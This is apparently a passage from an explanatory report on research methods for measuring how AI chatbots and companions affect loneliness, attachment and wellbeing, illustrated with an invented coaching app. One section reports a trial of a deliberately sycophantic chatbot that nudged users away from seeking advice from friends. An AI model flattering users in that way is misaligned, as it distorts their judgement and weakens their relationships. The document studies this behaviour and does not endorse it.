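| Positive mood after a conversation | +2.5 (1.4 to 3.7) | The lift from warm chatbots faded |

Habituation to the warm chatbots explains only about half of the fall from 11 points to 4. Their ratings dropped by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points between the first session and the twentieth. The rest came from people coming to like the cold chatbots, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session, or 3.6 points in total. A test limited to the first session would have made the lasting appeal of warmth look nearly three times as large as it was.

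The rise in separation distress is harder to interpret, because most of it came in the final week. Each week, people rated how much they agreed that they were sad the week's conversations were over. In the first three weeks they knew they would be back on Monday, but in the fourth the conversations were over for good. The ratings show that people minded losing the chatbot, and minded more if it was warm, but they are weaker evidence that attachment grew steadily from week to week.

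### Saying goodbye

Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment by seeing whether participants would spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye or finish at once. Pay was the same either way. In the four-week trial, 44% chose to say goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 66 out of 100, compared with 36 for those who finished at once, which suggests that the choice reflected more than habitual politeness.

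On average, people did not say goodbye significantly more often to warm chatbots than to cold ones, because they also said goodbye unusually often to the coldest version. Saying goodbye to the coldest version seems to have brought them little benefit. About 16% of those who did so felt more negative towards the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions.

The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after four weeks as after a single session, which implies a rate of roughly 28% after one session. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials. Both groups came from the same pool, but they may still have differed in how willing they were to give up their time, since anyone who stayed in a study for a month had already shown some patience.

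### More warmth was not always better

The dose response, meaning how the effect changed as the dose rose, was curved. Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future peaked at a moderately warm dose, around +0.5, and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They suggest that claims of lived experience and displays of emotion put people off when they exceed what people expect from a machine.

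With a curve like this, a trial that compares only two versions can miss the effect. Suppose enjoyment of the invented app averages 50 with a plain coach, 58 with a moderately warm one and 51 with a very warm one. A company that compared only the plain and very warm coaches would find a 1-point difference and conclude that warmth hardly matters. It would need to test at least three levels of warmth, and preferably five, to see the peak.

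The peak is also close to the level of models companies already sell. Kirk and colleagues placed other models on the same scale and found that the median model released in 2025 was equivalent to a dose of about +0.28.

### Health after four weeks

The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into one score for emotional health and another for social health. After four weeks, the warm and cold chatbots had the same effect on emotional health, with a difference of 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, the difference was 0.04 SD in favour of the warm ones (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out a sizeable advantage for either kind. The trial can't show whether talking to a chatbot for a month is better than not talking to one, because everyone in it had a chatbot.

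People who talked about emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about politics, by 0.06 SD (0.01 to 0.11). On the invented app's calmness scale, that would be 1.2 points out of 100. The comparison is fair because topics were randomly assigned, but it doesn't show whether the emotional conversations worsened people's emotional health or the political ones improved it. People who discuss their troubles every day may also notice them more when filling in a questionnaire.

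To find out which it was, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with the single-session group. Emotional health was practically the same after a month of emotional conversations (0.01 SD higher, −0.04 to 0.07) and 0.09 SD higher after a month of political conversations (the paper gives an interval of 0.08 to 0.25, which looks like a misprint). They conclude that emotional talk probably did no direct harm, but may have kept people from benefiting from something else they could have been doing.

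This is the weakest comparison in the study because it again compares one trial with the other. People in the four-week trial also answered far more questions and had a paid daily routine. A group randomly assigned to the same routine without a chatbot would have separated the chatbot's effect from the routine's.

### What the "dependency" profile means

Kirk and colleagues also fitted one line to each person's ratings of liking and another to their separation distress, then sorted people by whether each line went up or down.

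| Liking | Separation distress | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 45% |
| Down | Down | 18% |
| Up | Down | 14% |
| Down | Up | 23% |

They describe the last group as showing signs of becoming dependent. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more person fell into this group, so the "number needed to harm" was 23. This implies that the group included roughly 25% of people with warm chatbots and 21% of those with cold ones. The number needed to harm was 11 when people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional conversations were compared with people who had neither.

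Because the warmth and topics were assigned at random, we can fairly conclude that they made this pattern more common. But the pattern falls far short of addiction. A person whose liking slipped from 80 to 78 while her sadness rose from 5 to 8 would count as showing it, even if she never thought about the chatbot again. Nobody measured whether people lost control of their use or neglected anything for it, and they could not have used this chatbot much more than the study allowed. Sadness also jumped in the final week, which tilted many people's trend lines upwards. The pattern is useful as an early warning that would justify a longer trial with a proper measure of dependence.

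### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Kirk's participants had a fixed schedule, but people in another four-week trial could decide how long to talk, as long as they used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this trial, the volunteer trial that Phang's team at OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person to have personal conversations, impersonal ones or conversations on any topic they liked. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT in total.

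The four outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. None of them differed significantly between the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot for longer, whatever their condition, did worse on all four.

The researchers changed how they presented these results. The March 2025 abstract emphasised that voice chatbots had seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, although this advantage shrank among heavy users. The discussion began by saying that participants were less lonely on average after the study, but that long daily use "can reinforce" bad outcomes. By October, the title referred to "extended" chatbot use, and Fang, Liu and colleagues reported in the abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) that they had detected no significant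 effects of the assigned conditions. They then discussed the participants who had chosen to use the chatbot more. The newer abstract is the better guide because it separates what the researchers randomised from what they only observed.

As Ruan and colleagues note, the trial had no group that went without a chatbot. The average fall in loneliness therefore can't be attributed to ChatGPT. People also tend to report feeling worse the first time they are surveyed than they do later, which could produce a fall on its own.

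### Why chosen use is not a dose

Longer use can be linked to worse outcomes even when every minute of use helps, so the link doesn't establish a dose response, in which each extra minute does a little more damage. For example, two groups of people using the invented app might begin with the same distress, 40 out of 100, and then everyone in one group loses their job in the second week.

| | Ordinary month | Lost a job |
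|---|---|---|
| Distress at the start | 40 | 40 |
| Distress in week 4 if they had no app | 40 | 60 |
| Minutes they choose to use the app each evening | 10 | 20 |
| Relief, at 3 points for every 10 minutes | 3 | 6 |
| Distress that researchers record in week 4 | 37 | 54 |

Each extra minute of use removes 0.3 points of distress, but the heavier users end up 17 points more distressed because the job loss increased both their distress and their use of the app. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. Researchers who ignored it and treated minutes as a dose would wrongly conclude that each extra minute adds 1.7 points.

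Soon after the first version of the MIT and OpenAI trial appeared, critics argued that lonelier people probably chose to use the chatbot more. They doubted that it could do much harm when people used it for 5.3 minutes a day on average and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. They also objected that the control group could talk about anything, so its conversations might have been as personal as those of the group assigned personal topics. The group assigned impersonal topics would have been a cleaner control. The critics added that the trial did not show chatbots to be safe, since slower harms might not appear in four weeks of light use.

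The critics' main point is sound, but one of their remedies would not fix the problem. Fang's team adjusted the final scores for each person's starting score. The critics wanted them to analyse the change in each person's score instead, because someone who began very lonely might improve and still finish lonelier than most. The adjustment already deals with much of that difficulty, since it compares people who started about equally lonely. Neither method can account for what happens during the month. In the example, both groups start at 40, so adjusting for the starting score makes no difference, and the change scores (−3 and +14) are just as misleading.

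The critics would also have kept the fall in average loneliness as the trial's main finding, which is hard to defend because the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that Cathy Mengying Fang herself was wary of people concluding that more use necessarily does harm.

The reliable solution, which the critics also recommended, is to assign the amount of use randomly. The invented app could limit some users to 5 minutes an evening and others to 10 or 20. If limits seem too artificial, the company could randomly send some users a reminder every night and others one a week. Suppose the nightly reminders raise average use from 6 minutes to 10 and lower average distress by 1.2 points. Dividing 1.2 by the 4 extra minutes gives a benefit of 0.3 points per minute. This estimate is valid only if reminders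 affect distress solely by changing how much people use the app, which would be false if the reminders themselves annoyed people.

The same caution applies to any other trait that participants bring to a trial or develop during it. In the Replika trial described earlier, Guingrich and Graziano found that people who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it had affected their relationships more. They propose that seeing it as human leads to the social effects. It may, but people who wanted more social connection were also more likely to see Replika as human, and that wish could have influenced both how human it seemed to them and how much they said it affected their relationships. In Kirk's study, the researchers avoided this problem by choosing the dose of the steering vector themselves.

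### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues tested both single and repeated conversations, so their results show how well one session predicts the effects of several weeks. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD).

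People who used such a chatbot in the three-week trial described earlier did not withdraw from their friends, although that result might suggest they would. They were, however, slightly less satisfied with their social contact than the neutral group.

When they wanted advice, people in the sycophantic group favored friends and family over the chatbot by less than people in the neutral group did. The difference was 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.19 SD. It appeared early and then persisted, which is evidence of a lasting effect but not of a growing one. The groups did not differ significantly on the three other main outcomes, which were feeling understood by people, intellectual humility and rating oneself above average.

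People did feel increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations, and the rise was steeper with the sycophantic version. Kirk and colleagues found a decline instead. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results. Ibrahim's team used GPT-4o, and everyone discussed personal problems, while half of Kirk's participants debated policy with a weaker model. Until someone varies these features within one trial, we can't safely assume that people will feel either more or less understood by a new product over time.

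Ibrahim and colleagues attribute 41% of the drop in social satisfaction to a smaller gap between how understood people felt by other people and by the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. But the gap itself was not randomly assigned. A user who quarrelled with her friends that month would feel less understood by them and less satisfied with their company, whichever chatbot she had.

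The trial included a group without AI, but Ruan and colleagues point out that the main results compare the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one. The group without AI filled in only the first and last surveys, so its data can't show what would have happened from week to week. Its dropout rate was also lower, with 10% failing to complete both surveys, while 15.7% of those with a chatbot failed to complete all 12 sessions. The published test for uneven dropout appears to cover only the three chatbot groups.

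### A calendar for the invented app

The coaching app trial proposed earlier had three groups: one with the app, one with a recorded breathing exercise and one that carried on with usual life. To see what happens when access ends, the researchers could randomly give app users either four or eight weeks of access, telling them at the start that it will be one or the other. Users should not learn which they have until they have filled in the week-4 questionnaires. Otherwise the prospect of losing the app could affect their answers, as it seems to have done in Kirk's final week.

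| When | What to ask or record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The week before | A practice round, then the full questionnaires and what people usually do at 9 p.m. | Where each person started |
| First evening | Enjoyment and calmness just after the session | The size of the first impression |
| Every Friday, weeks 1 to 4 | How much people enjoyed the week's sessions, how much they would mind missing the next one, and minutes of use | Whether wanting rises while liking falls |
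| End of week 4 | The full questionnaires | Whether the app's main claim is true |
| End of week 6 | Calmness over the past week, what people now do at 9 p.m., and whether they have looked for a replacement | What happens when half the app users lose access |
| Three months | The full questionnaires | Whether any benefit or harm lasts |

The recording group should answer the Friday questions too, because people can also tire of a recording or come to depend on it. The usual-life group can answer them about whatever it did in the evenings.

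The researchers should include minutes of use in the calendar to describe what people did. They shouldn't use those minutes to estimate the effect of using the app more unless they also randomly assign limits or reminders.

Suppose that in week 6 calmness averages 61 among people who still have the app and 56 in the usual-life group. If people who lost the app two weeks earlier also average 61, they have probably learned something they can still use without it. If they average 56, the benefit lasts only while people use the app, which may be acceptable if the company says so. If they average 52, losing the app has left them less calm than if they had never had it. The three-month questionnaires would then show whether they recover.

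## Learning from people who already use these systems

In a trial like that one, everyone is new to the invented app because researchers recruit people first and then decide who gets it. The app's customers went looking for it, perhaps during a bad month, and some may have used it every evening for a year. To learn how it affects them, researchers can ask some to stop using it, follow them over time, or study what happens when people suddenly start using such a system or lose it.

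### Why new users can be a poor guide

Suppose researchers test the invented app on 100 volunteers. Ninety of them would never have downloaded it, and it makes them 1 point calmer. The other ten are lonely people who would have downloaded it anyway, and it makes them 4 points less calm because they use it instead of phoning anyone. The average effect is (90 × 1 − 10 × 4) ÷ 100 = +0.5 points of calm. That average is correct for the volunteers, but the app's actual customers are all like the ten people it harms.

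The error can also go in the opposite direction. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment with 12,365 French adults. The researchers asked half of them to have personal conversations with AI chatbots for 28 days, while the rest lived as usual. People in the chatbot group enjoyed the conversations, but they ended the month lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, and they ate more meals alone. This is good evidence against telling people in general to confide in a chatbot every day. But isolated people who choose an AI companion might fare better, because they have less company to give up.

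Long-standing users may also have arranged their lives around the system, which beginners can't do in four weeks. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for studying existing users because researchers will have fewer beginners to recruit as more people take up AI.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, ran a deactivation experiment, a randomised trial in which existing users give up a technology for a set time. Economists had already used this method to study Facebook. Between May and July 2026, the team studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had used it for at least a month. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 for one day.

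A Chrome extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including any sent from a phone. The researchers would have missed anyone who used a different assistant on their phone and didn't admit it. As far as the researchers could tell, 81% of the people in the two-week group who completed the final survey had kept to the rule throughout.

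Participants who stayed off AI for two weeks earned a bonus of $80, and those in the control group earned $5.71 for their single day. The researchers gave the control group one day without AI, instead of none, to reduce demand effects and to keep dropout similar in the two groups. This probably reduced demand effects only partly, because someone who gives up AI for two weeks has more reason to expect a change in her social life than someone who gives it up for a day. Dropout was still uneven. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, but only 74% of the control group did, perhaps because they had less money at stake. If the control participants who dropped out had become busier with friends, the comparison would make giving up AI look better than it was. An analysis that adjusted for the uneven dropout gave a similar result, but it could adjust only for differences the researchers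 had measured.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the control group, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19, calculated from the reported p-value. The difference would be 2 points on a 100-point scale with the SD of 20 used for the invented app. The study found no significant effect on emotional state or on broader psychological well-being. The researchers had registered loneliness and emotional state as two separate predictions and did not adjust for testing both. With a strict adjustment, the loneliness result would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance.

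The changes in people's social lives make the loneliness result more believable. The two-week group reported more in-person contact (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD). In daily surveys, they also reported more social interactions than the control group, and the gap widened over the two weeks. They did not work significantly more or less. Some wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. But only 8% of the written answers mentioned turning to people for something they would have sought from AI, and 42% described little or no change in their social lives.

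Two weeks after the break ended, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 SD, and reported using AI much less than the control group, by 0.43 SD. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages sent or time spent. The records vary a lot between people, which might have hidden a real reduction. Or people who had just spent two weeks without AI may have overstated how much they had changed, in which case they may have overstated the social benefits too.

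The participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Productivity was the most frequent purpose, or tied for it, for 84% of them, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore suggests that even an assistant used for emails and shopping can replace small exchanges with other people, but it provides little evidence about what would happen to someone who gave up a companion they talk to every night. Participants also had to be willing to stop using ChatGPT for $40 a week, which would exclude anyone too attached to it to accept that amount. OpenAI's grant programme helped to pay participants, but Zhao and colleagues state that the company had no role in the design or analysis.

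### Why stopping is not the reverse of starting

Suppose a woman phoned her sister four times a week before she started using the app, and once a week after a year with it. Researchers then take the app away for two weeks, and she phones twice a week. The experiment shows that having the app reduces her calls by one a week, but taking it up reduced them by three. Her sister has found other things to do on those evenings, and two weeks isn't long enough to restore the habit.

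Removal can also make a system look more useful than it is. People who give up coffee often get headaches for a few days, but that doesn't mean coffee had been curing headaches. Likewise, someone used to talking to the app at 9 p.m. might sleep badly at first without it, even if it never improved her sleep. But if the app has taught her to calm herself, she will stay calm when it is gone, and a removal experiment would miss that benefit.

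A deactivation experiment is therefore best treated as a test of what happens when current users take a break. Participants in the Stanford experiment had also agreed to the break, knew when it would end and were paid for it. None of this is true of people who lose an AI companion because its maker closed down.

### A year on Character.AI

Researchers can also survey people more than once without changing how they use these systems. The Character.AI study mentioned earlier, in which some users donated their chats, began with a single survey. It covered 1,131 users in the United States, according to ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026). Fewer than 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but more than half described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner.

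Well-being was lower among people who used the chatbots mainly for companionship and had few people to turn to offline, but heavy use in general was not linked to lower well-being. Like Gallup's survey of young people, this is a single survey, so it can't show whether the chatbots were the cause.

The same Stanford group then surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), and 439 of them answered again about a year later. The researchers could no longer reach most of the others, who had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them. People who had been happier at the start were less likely to return, as were heavier users, so the raw averages are misleading. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 to 4.41, but at least part of that fall may be due to who answered the second survey.

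Zhang and colleagues corrected for dropout with a Heckman selection model, as they had for the donated chats. The correction had a better basis this time, because the number of tasks participants had previously completed on Prolific strongly predicted whether they returned and probably has little to do with their well-being. The researchers acknowledge that the correction can't remove all of the bias.

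People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and they also used them more for companionship and confided in them more. About a quarter of those who returned for the second survey had stopped using Character.AI. Intensity of use in the first survey had no significant direct link to well-being in the second (−0.03 SD) once the researchers accounted for starting well-being and later use. But people who used chatbots more at the time of the second survey reported lower well-being and less time with other people in person.

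The researchers interpret this as a chain in which early use leads to continued use, which reduces time with people and so lowers well-being. They measured continued use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so only the first link spans the year. If a user's closest friends had moved away during the year, that alone could explain all three. The part of the chain that runs through time with people is also small, at about 0.02 SD, or 0.4 points on the invented app's scale.

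To check whether the timing mattered, the team replaced people's use at the second survey with simulated values for earlier points in the year. Use was still linked to lower well-being, but the link weakened as the simulated values came closer to those from the first survey. This could mean that much of the link reflects what was going on in people's lives at the time of the second survey. Simulated values can't settle the question, though, and a third survey halfway through the year would have been better evidence.

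### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who both worked on the trial that compared a chatbot with texting a peer, collected data at more points in time. Their paper, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), describes a twelve-month study of adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys, which were four months apart, and 979 answered all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had recently used chatbots socially, for example to chat regularly or to ask for advice about life decisions.

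People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who used chatbots more also tended to feel more isolated four months later. Researchers often use a cross-lagged model to study influences that may run in both directions like this. The model predicts each thing from earlier values of both. For users of the invented app, with loneliness on a scale from 0 to 100, the two equations might be:

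loneliness in May = 10 + 0.8 × loneliness in January + 0.8 × evenings of use a week in January

evenings of use a week in May = 0.6 × evenings in January + 0.02 × loneliness in January

Two women both rate their loneliness as 50 in January. One uses the app five evenings a week and the other never does. The first equation predicts loneliness of 10 + 40 + 4 = 54 in May for the user and 50 for the other woman. Because they started equally lonely, the model attributes the 4-point difference to the app. The second equation covers selection, the tendency of lonelier people to choose to use the app more. It predicts that someone who starts with a loneliness score of 80 instead of 50 will use the app 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 more evenings a week by May, even if her use in January was the same.

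This separates cause from selection only if nothing else, such as a relationship that is falling apart, raises both use in January and loneliness in May. Folk and Dunn asked about break-ups, house moves, new relationships and becoming a parent, which reduces this problem. But a survey can't cover everything that might matter, such as a slowly fading friendship.

The model also assumes that the researchers measured starting loneliness accurately. Suppose the woman who uses the app usually scores 55 but scored 50 in January because she had just had a good weekend. By May she is back to 55. The model counts this as an increase in loneliness after using the app, although she has only returned to her usual level. Lonely people are more likely to use the app, so this error is more common among users and makes the app falsely appear to increase loneliness.

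Permanent differences between people cause similar trouble. A shy person may always be somewhat lonelier and always use the app more. With newer versions of the model, researchers compare each person with her own average to see whether she becomes lonelier than usual after using the app more than usual. The gap between surveys also has to suit the effect. With four months between them, researchers would miss an hour of relief on a bad evening, and might miss harm that takes years to build up.

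Folk and Dunn also asked about social connection more broadly. People who felt less connected again went on to use chatbots more, but this time using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that a person's overall sense of connection is stable, so subtle effects should appear first in feelings of isolation. That is plausible, but isolation was measured by a single question, and single questions are the most exposed to the good-weekend problem.

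Both measures support the idea that lonely people turn to chatbots, as critics suspected of the heavy users in the MIT and OpenAI trial. The evidence that chatbots then make people lonelier is weaker, because it depends on the measure. Folk and Dunn called their analyses exploratory and urged caution about drawing strong conclusions.

### Forum posts before and after taking up a companion

Some people write online for years before they try an AI companion, so researchers can compare what they wrote before and after. A control community helps separate the companion's effect from everything else that changed. Suppose that 4% of posts by a companion app's users express distress in the year before they start using it, and 7% in the year after. Among similar people on a gardening forum, the share rises from 4% to 5% over the same period, perhaps because of a recession. The estimated effect is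 (7 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 2 percentage points. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that without the app, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Replika users on Reddit. They matched 1,984 people who had written phrases like "my Replika" with people who had similar posting habits and language. One comparison group discussed chatbots such as ChatGPT, another discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, and a third posted about films or cute animals. Software then classified each person's posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum.

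Signs of loneliness increased more among Replika users than in any of the three comparison groups. The relative difference was between 63% and 106%, but this was apparently only about half a percentage point of all posts, because few posts expressed loneliness to begin with. Posts with signs of suicidal thoughts also became more common relative to all three groups. The results for anxiety depended on the method and the comparison group, and one analysis found a 20% drop relative to people who discussed voice assistants.

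These increases could have causes other than Replika, because people often start using a companion when something has gone wrong. In interviews for the same study, users described turning to one during loneliness, grief or the end of a relationship, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups had similar trends beforehand, but a bereavement in the week before someone downloads Replika would not show up in the trend for the previous year.

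The starting date is also uncertain, since people may use Replika for months before they post about it. The kinds of posts also change at that date, because by definition only the year after it includes posts in a Replika forum. One of these, which the researchers paraphrase, is from someone who is losing friends and wonders whether Replika could help with the loneliness. Software would reasonably count this as a sign of loneliness, but the person may have been just as lonely a year earlier and had no forum in which to say so.

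The Replika trial described earlier shows that researchers can randomly assign people to use a companion, at least for three weeks with willing volunteers, although Yuan and colleagues argue that doing so is neither practical nor ethical. Their better argument for using forum posts is that the posts cover two years in the lives of people who chose a companion for themselves.

### When a companion changes or disappears

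When a company changes or closes an AI companion, it affects all the companion's users at once, whatever is going on in their lives. A user's own troubles are therefore much less likely to coincide with the change than with the day she chose to start using the companion. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 such disruptions between February 2023 and May 2026. They include the closure of the companion service Soulmate, Replika's removal of erotic role-play, and OpenAI's withdrawal of the model GPT-4o, which some users had come to regard as a friend.

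Nineteen of these events had enough forum posts to compare the 90 days before with the two weeks after. The researchers used forums about films, mental health and Alexa to account for wider changes in what people were writing. After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds for stress rose by 6%. The odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 11%, though the 95% interval includes no change. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%.

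The reaction was stronger when the company removed something the relationship depended on, such as the model itself or a kind of conversation. Signs of loneliness increased more when users got no practical help, such as a way to save their old conversations. These comparisons are less certain because they divide only 19 events into groups that may differ in other ways.

Posts on a forum can also become more distressed without any member feeling worse. After an unpopular update, upset users post more, former users come back to complain, and contented ones stay quiet. Do and colleagues analysed each forum as a whole rather than following individuals, so they can't tell how much of the rise came from a change in who was posting. For most kinds of disruption, they also included only cases where users were known to have reacted badly, which probably makes the average reaction look stronger than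 it would across all changes.

Distress after losing a companion shows a risk of removing one suddenly, but it doesn't show that the companion had been good for its users, because people can also suffer when they lose something that was harming them. The ChatGPT users who became less lonely had volunteered for a short break from a mostly practical tool, so their results give no reason to expect that people will feel better when a company deletes the companion they confide in.

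The Replika study sampled people who had posted in the Replika forum from January 2023 onwards, and Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023. Some of the distress in their later posts may have been about losing part of the companion rather than having one.

### Three designs for the invented app

Suppose the coaching app has been on sale for a year. Before running a deactivation experiment, its makers should ask customers how much money they would want to give it up for two weeks. If most nightly users want more than the company will pay, the experiment will leave out the customers most likely to depend on the app. The other two designs can include these people, but neither uses random assignment.

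| Design | Question it answers | Main bias | What it would show for the invented app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal: randomly assign some current users to stop for two weeks and others for one day | What happens when current users take a break? | Stopping has effects of its own, and the most attached users may refuse to take part | Whether customers are calmer or less calm during a fortnight without the app, and whether they phone anyone at 9 p.m. instead |
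| Following users: survey the same customers every four months for a year | Does heavier use come before a change in feeling, or after it? | Something the survey leaves out, such as a failing relationship, may change both | Whether customers who use the app more in January are less calm in May than others who started out equally calm |
| Sudden changes: compare forum posts before and after people start using the app, or after an update, with posts in a similar forum | What do people write just after they gain or lose the system? | People often start when life gets worse, and a different mix of people may post after an update | Whether signs of distress rise more than in the other forum, which would be a reason to investigate but not a measure of the effect on each customer |

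## Looking for harm before and after release

An average can hide harm. If the invented coaching app made 98 of every 100 users 6 points calmer and the other two 40 points less calm, average calmness would still rise by about 5 points. Researchers have to look deliberately for people like those two, and meditation researchers were slow to start looking.

### What people report depends on the question

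Lindahl and colleagues (2017) report in *The varieties of contemplative experience* that more than three-quarters of meditation studies did not actively assess adverse effects. *Systematic scoping review of interactions between analgesic drug therapy and mindfulness-based interventions* covers 40 trials of mindfulness for chronic pain, only nine of which reported anything about adverse events.

In 2020, Miguel Farias and colleagues reviewed the harms recorded in earlier studies of meditation, most often anxiety and depression. They found adverse events in 3.7% of people in experimental studies (cited in *Effects of a mindfulness-based program on the occupational balance and mental health*) and 33% of people in observational studies (according to *Adverse or therapeutic?*). Part of the gap is probably because people in an experiment often have to volunteer a complaint, while a survey asks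 everyone. Surveys also tend to cover years of practice, and people who had bad experiences may be more willing to fill them in.

The measured rate of harm depends on how researchers ask about it and what they count. Simon Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked US adults who had meditated about bad experiences in two ways. In answer to a single question, 32.3% said they had had challenging, difficult or distressing experiences, but 50% ticked at least one item on a checklist, according to *Adverse Experiences in Brief Meditation Practices* (Simonsson, Jiwani and colleagues, 2026). Willoughby Britton and colleagues (2021) asked 96 people who had taken a mindfulness course about 44 possible effects. Of those people, 58% had had at least one unpleasant effect, 37% said that an effect had interfered with their lives, and 6 to 14% had lasting bad effects.

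Beloborodova, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training*, asked users of a meditation app both a yes-or-no question and a checklist of experiences. Among 315 distressed students, 27.9% reported a challenging, difficult or distressing experience, and 65.4% ticked at least one item on the checklist. In a second trial, with distressed adults, the researchers asked only about "distressing" experiences, because an activity can be challenging and difficult without being harmful, as learning the violin is. Of 396 people, 10.1% said yes and 41.9% ticked an item. Fewer than half of those who ticked an item had found any of what they ticked distressing. People tended to rate one item, greater sensitivity to sound, as pleasant.

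Dropout adds more uncertainty. A quarter of the 530 adults who joined the second trial never answered these questions. If they had all left because of a bad experience, the true figure would be 32.8%, not 10.1%.

### Comparison groups get worse too

None of these percentages shows how often meditation causes harm, because people also have bad weeks when they don't meditate. Simonsson and colleagues randomly assigned 5,049 adults in the United States and Britain to listen to a meditation recording or use the internet as usual for five or ten minutes, then asked them whether they had had a distressing experience during the task. About 4% said yes. The odds were nearly the same with meditation as without it (1.05 times as high, 95% interval 0.76 to 1.47), and negative feelings were less likely to increase among the meditators. This is good evidence that one short recording is about as safe as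 ten minutes online, but the study didn't test months of practice or a silent retreat.

Beloborodova and colleagues also cite three trials of digital meditation courses in which meditators were less likely to get worse than people on a waiting list. This is reassuring, though the earlier doubts about waiting lists apply. Their own comparison is weaker. They concluded that meditation had not caused app users' bad experiences because the rates were similar among those who had meditated and those who had meditated little or not at all. But the second group had only 47 people, who had themselves chosen not to meditate more.

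*Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Kuyken, Ball and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger test, the MYRIAD trial, which randomly assigned British schools either to teach ten mindfulness lessons or to continue their usual social and emotional teaching. The analysis covered 84 schools and 8,376 pupils, most of them aged 11 to 13. A year later, the two groups did not differ in well-being, social and emotional difficulties or risk of depression. The confidence intervals ruled out any difference larger than 0.07 SD.

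On a scale from 0 to 60, average depression scores rose from 13.6 to 17.1 in the mindfulness schools and from 13.3 to 16.6 in the others, probably because early adolescence is a hard time for many children. Without a control group, the rise in the mindfulness schools would have looked like a serious harm. The numbers of pupils who reported self-harm at the end were also similar, with 389 in the mindfulness schools and 385 in the others.

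The trial did give some signs of harm. Pupils in the mindfulness schools did slightly worse on five of 28 secondary outcomes, including panic symptoms and inattention. The researchers measured each outcome twice, making 56 tests. Chance alone would produce about three significant differences, roughly half of them favouring mindfulness, but there were six, and all went against it. This pattern may indicate harm, but symptoms such as panic and obsessive thoughts tend to occur together, so a single chance difference between the groups could show up in several outcomes.

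Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues (2022), in *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence*, then looked at pupils already at high risk of mental health problems. After a year, their depression scores were 1.47 points higher with mindfulness lessons than without them (0.37 to 2.57), or about 0.12 SD. The researchers call the difference too small to matter clinically, yet conclude that the lessons may be unsuitable for such pupils. They also acknowledge that they ran many tests and got no more significant results than chance would produce. The finding is best treated as a warning to check in the next trial. The makers of the coaching app could register this check in advance for users who start with a high depression score.

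### How a test with simulated users works

Developers can look for some dangers before any real person uses the app by testing it with a simulated user, a language model that plays a person in conversation with the system. The makers of the coaching app, for example, could use one to see how the app handles a user in serious trouble.

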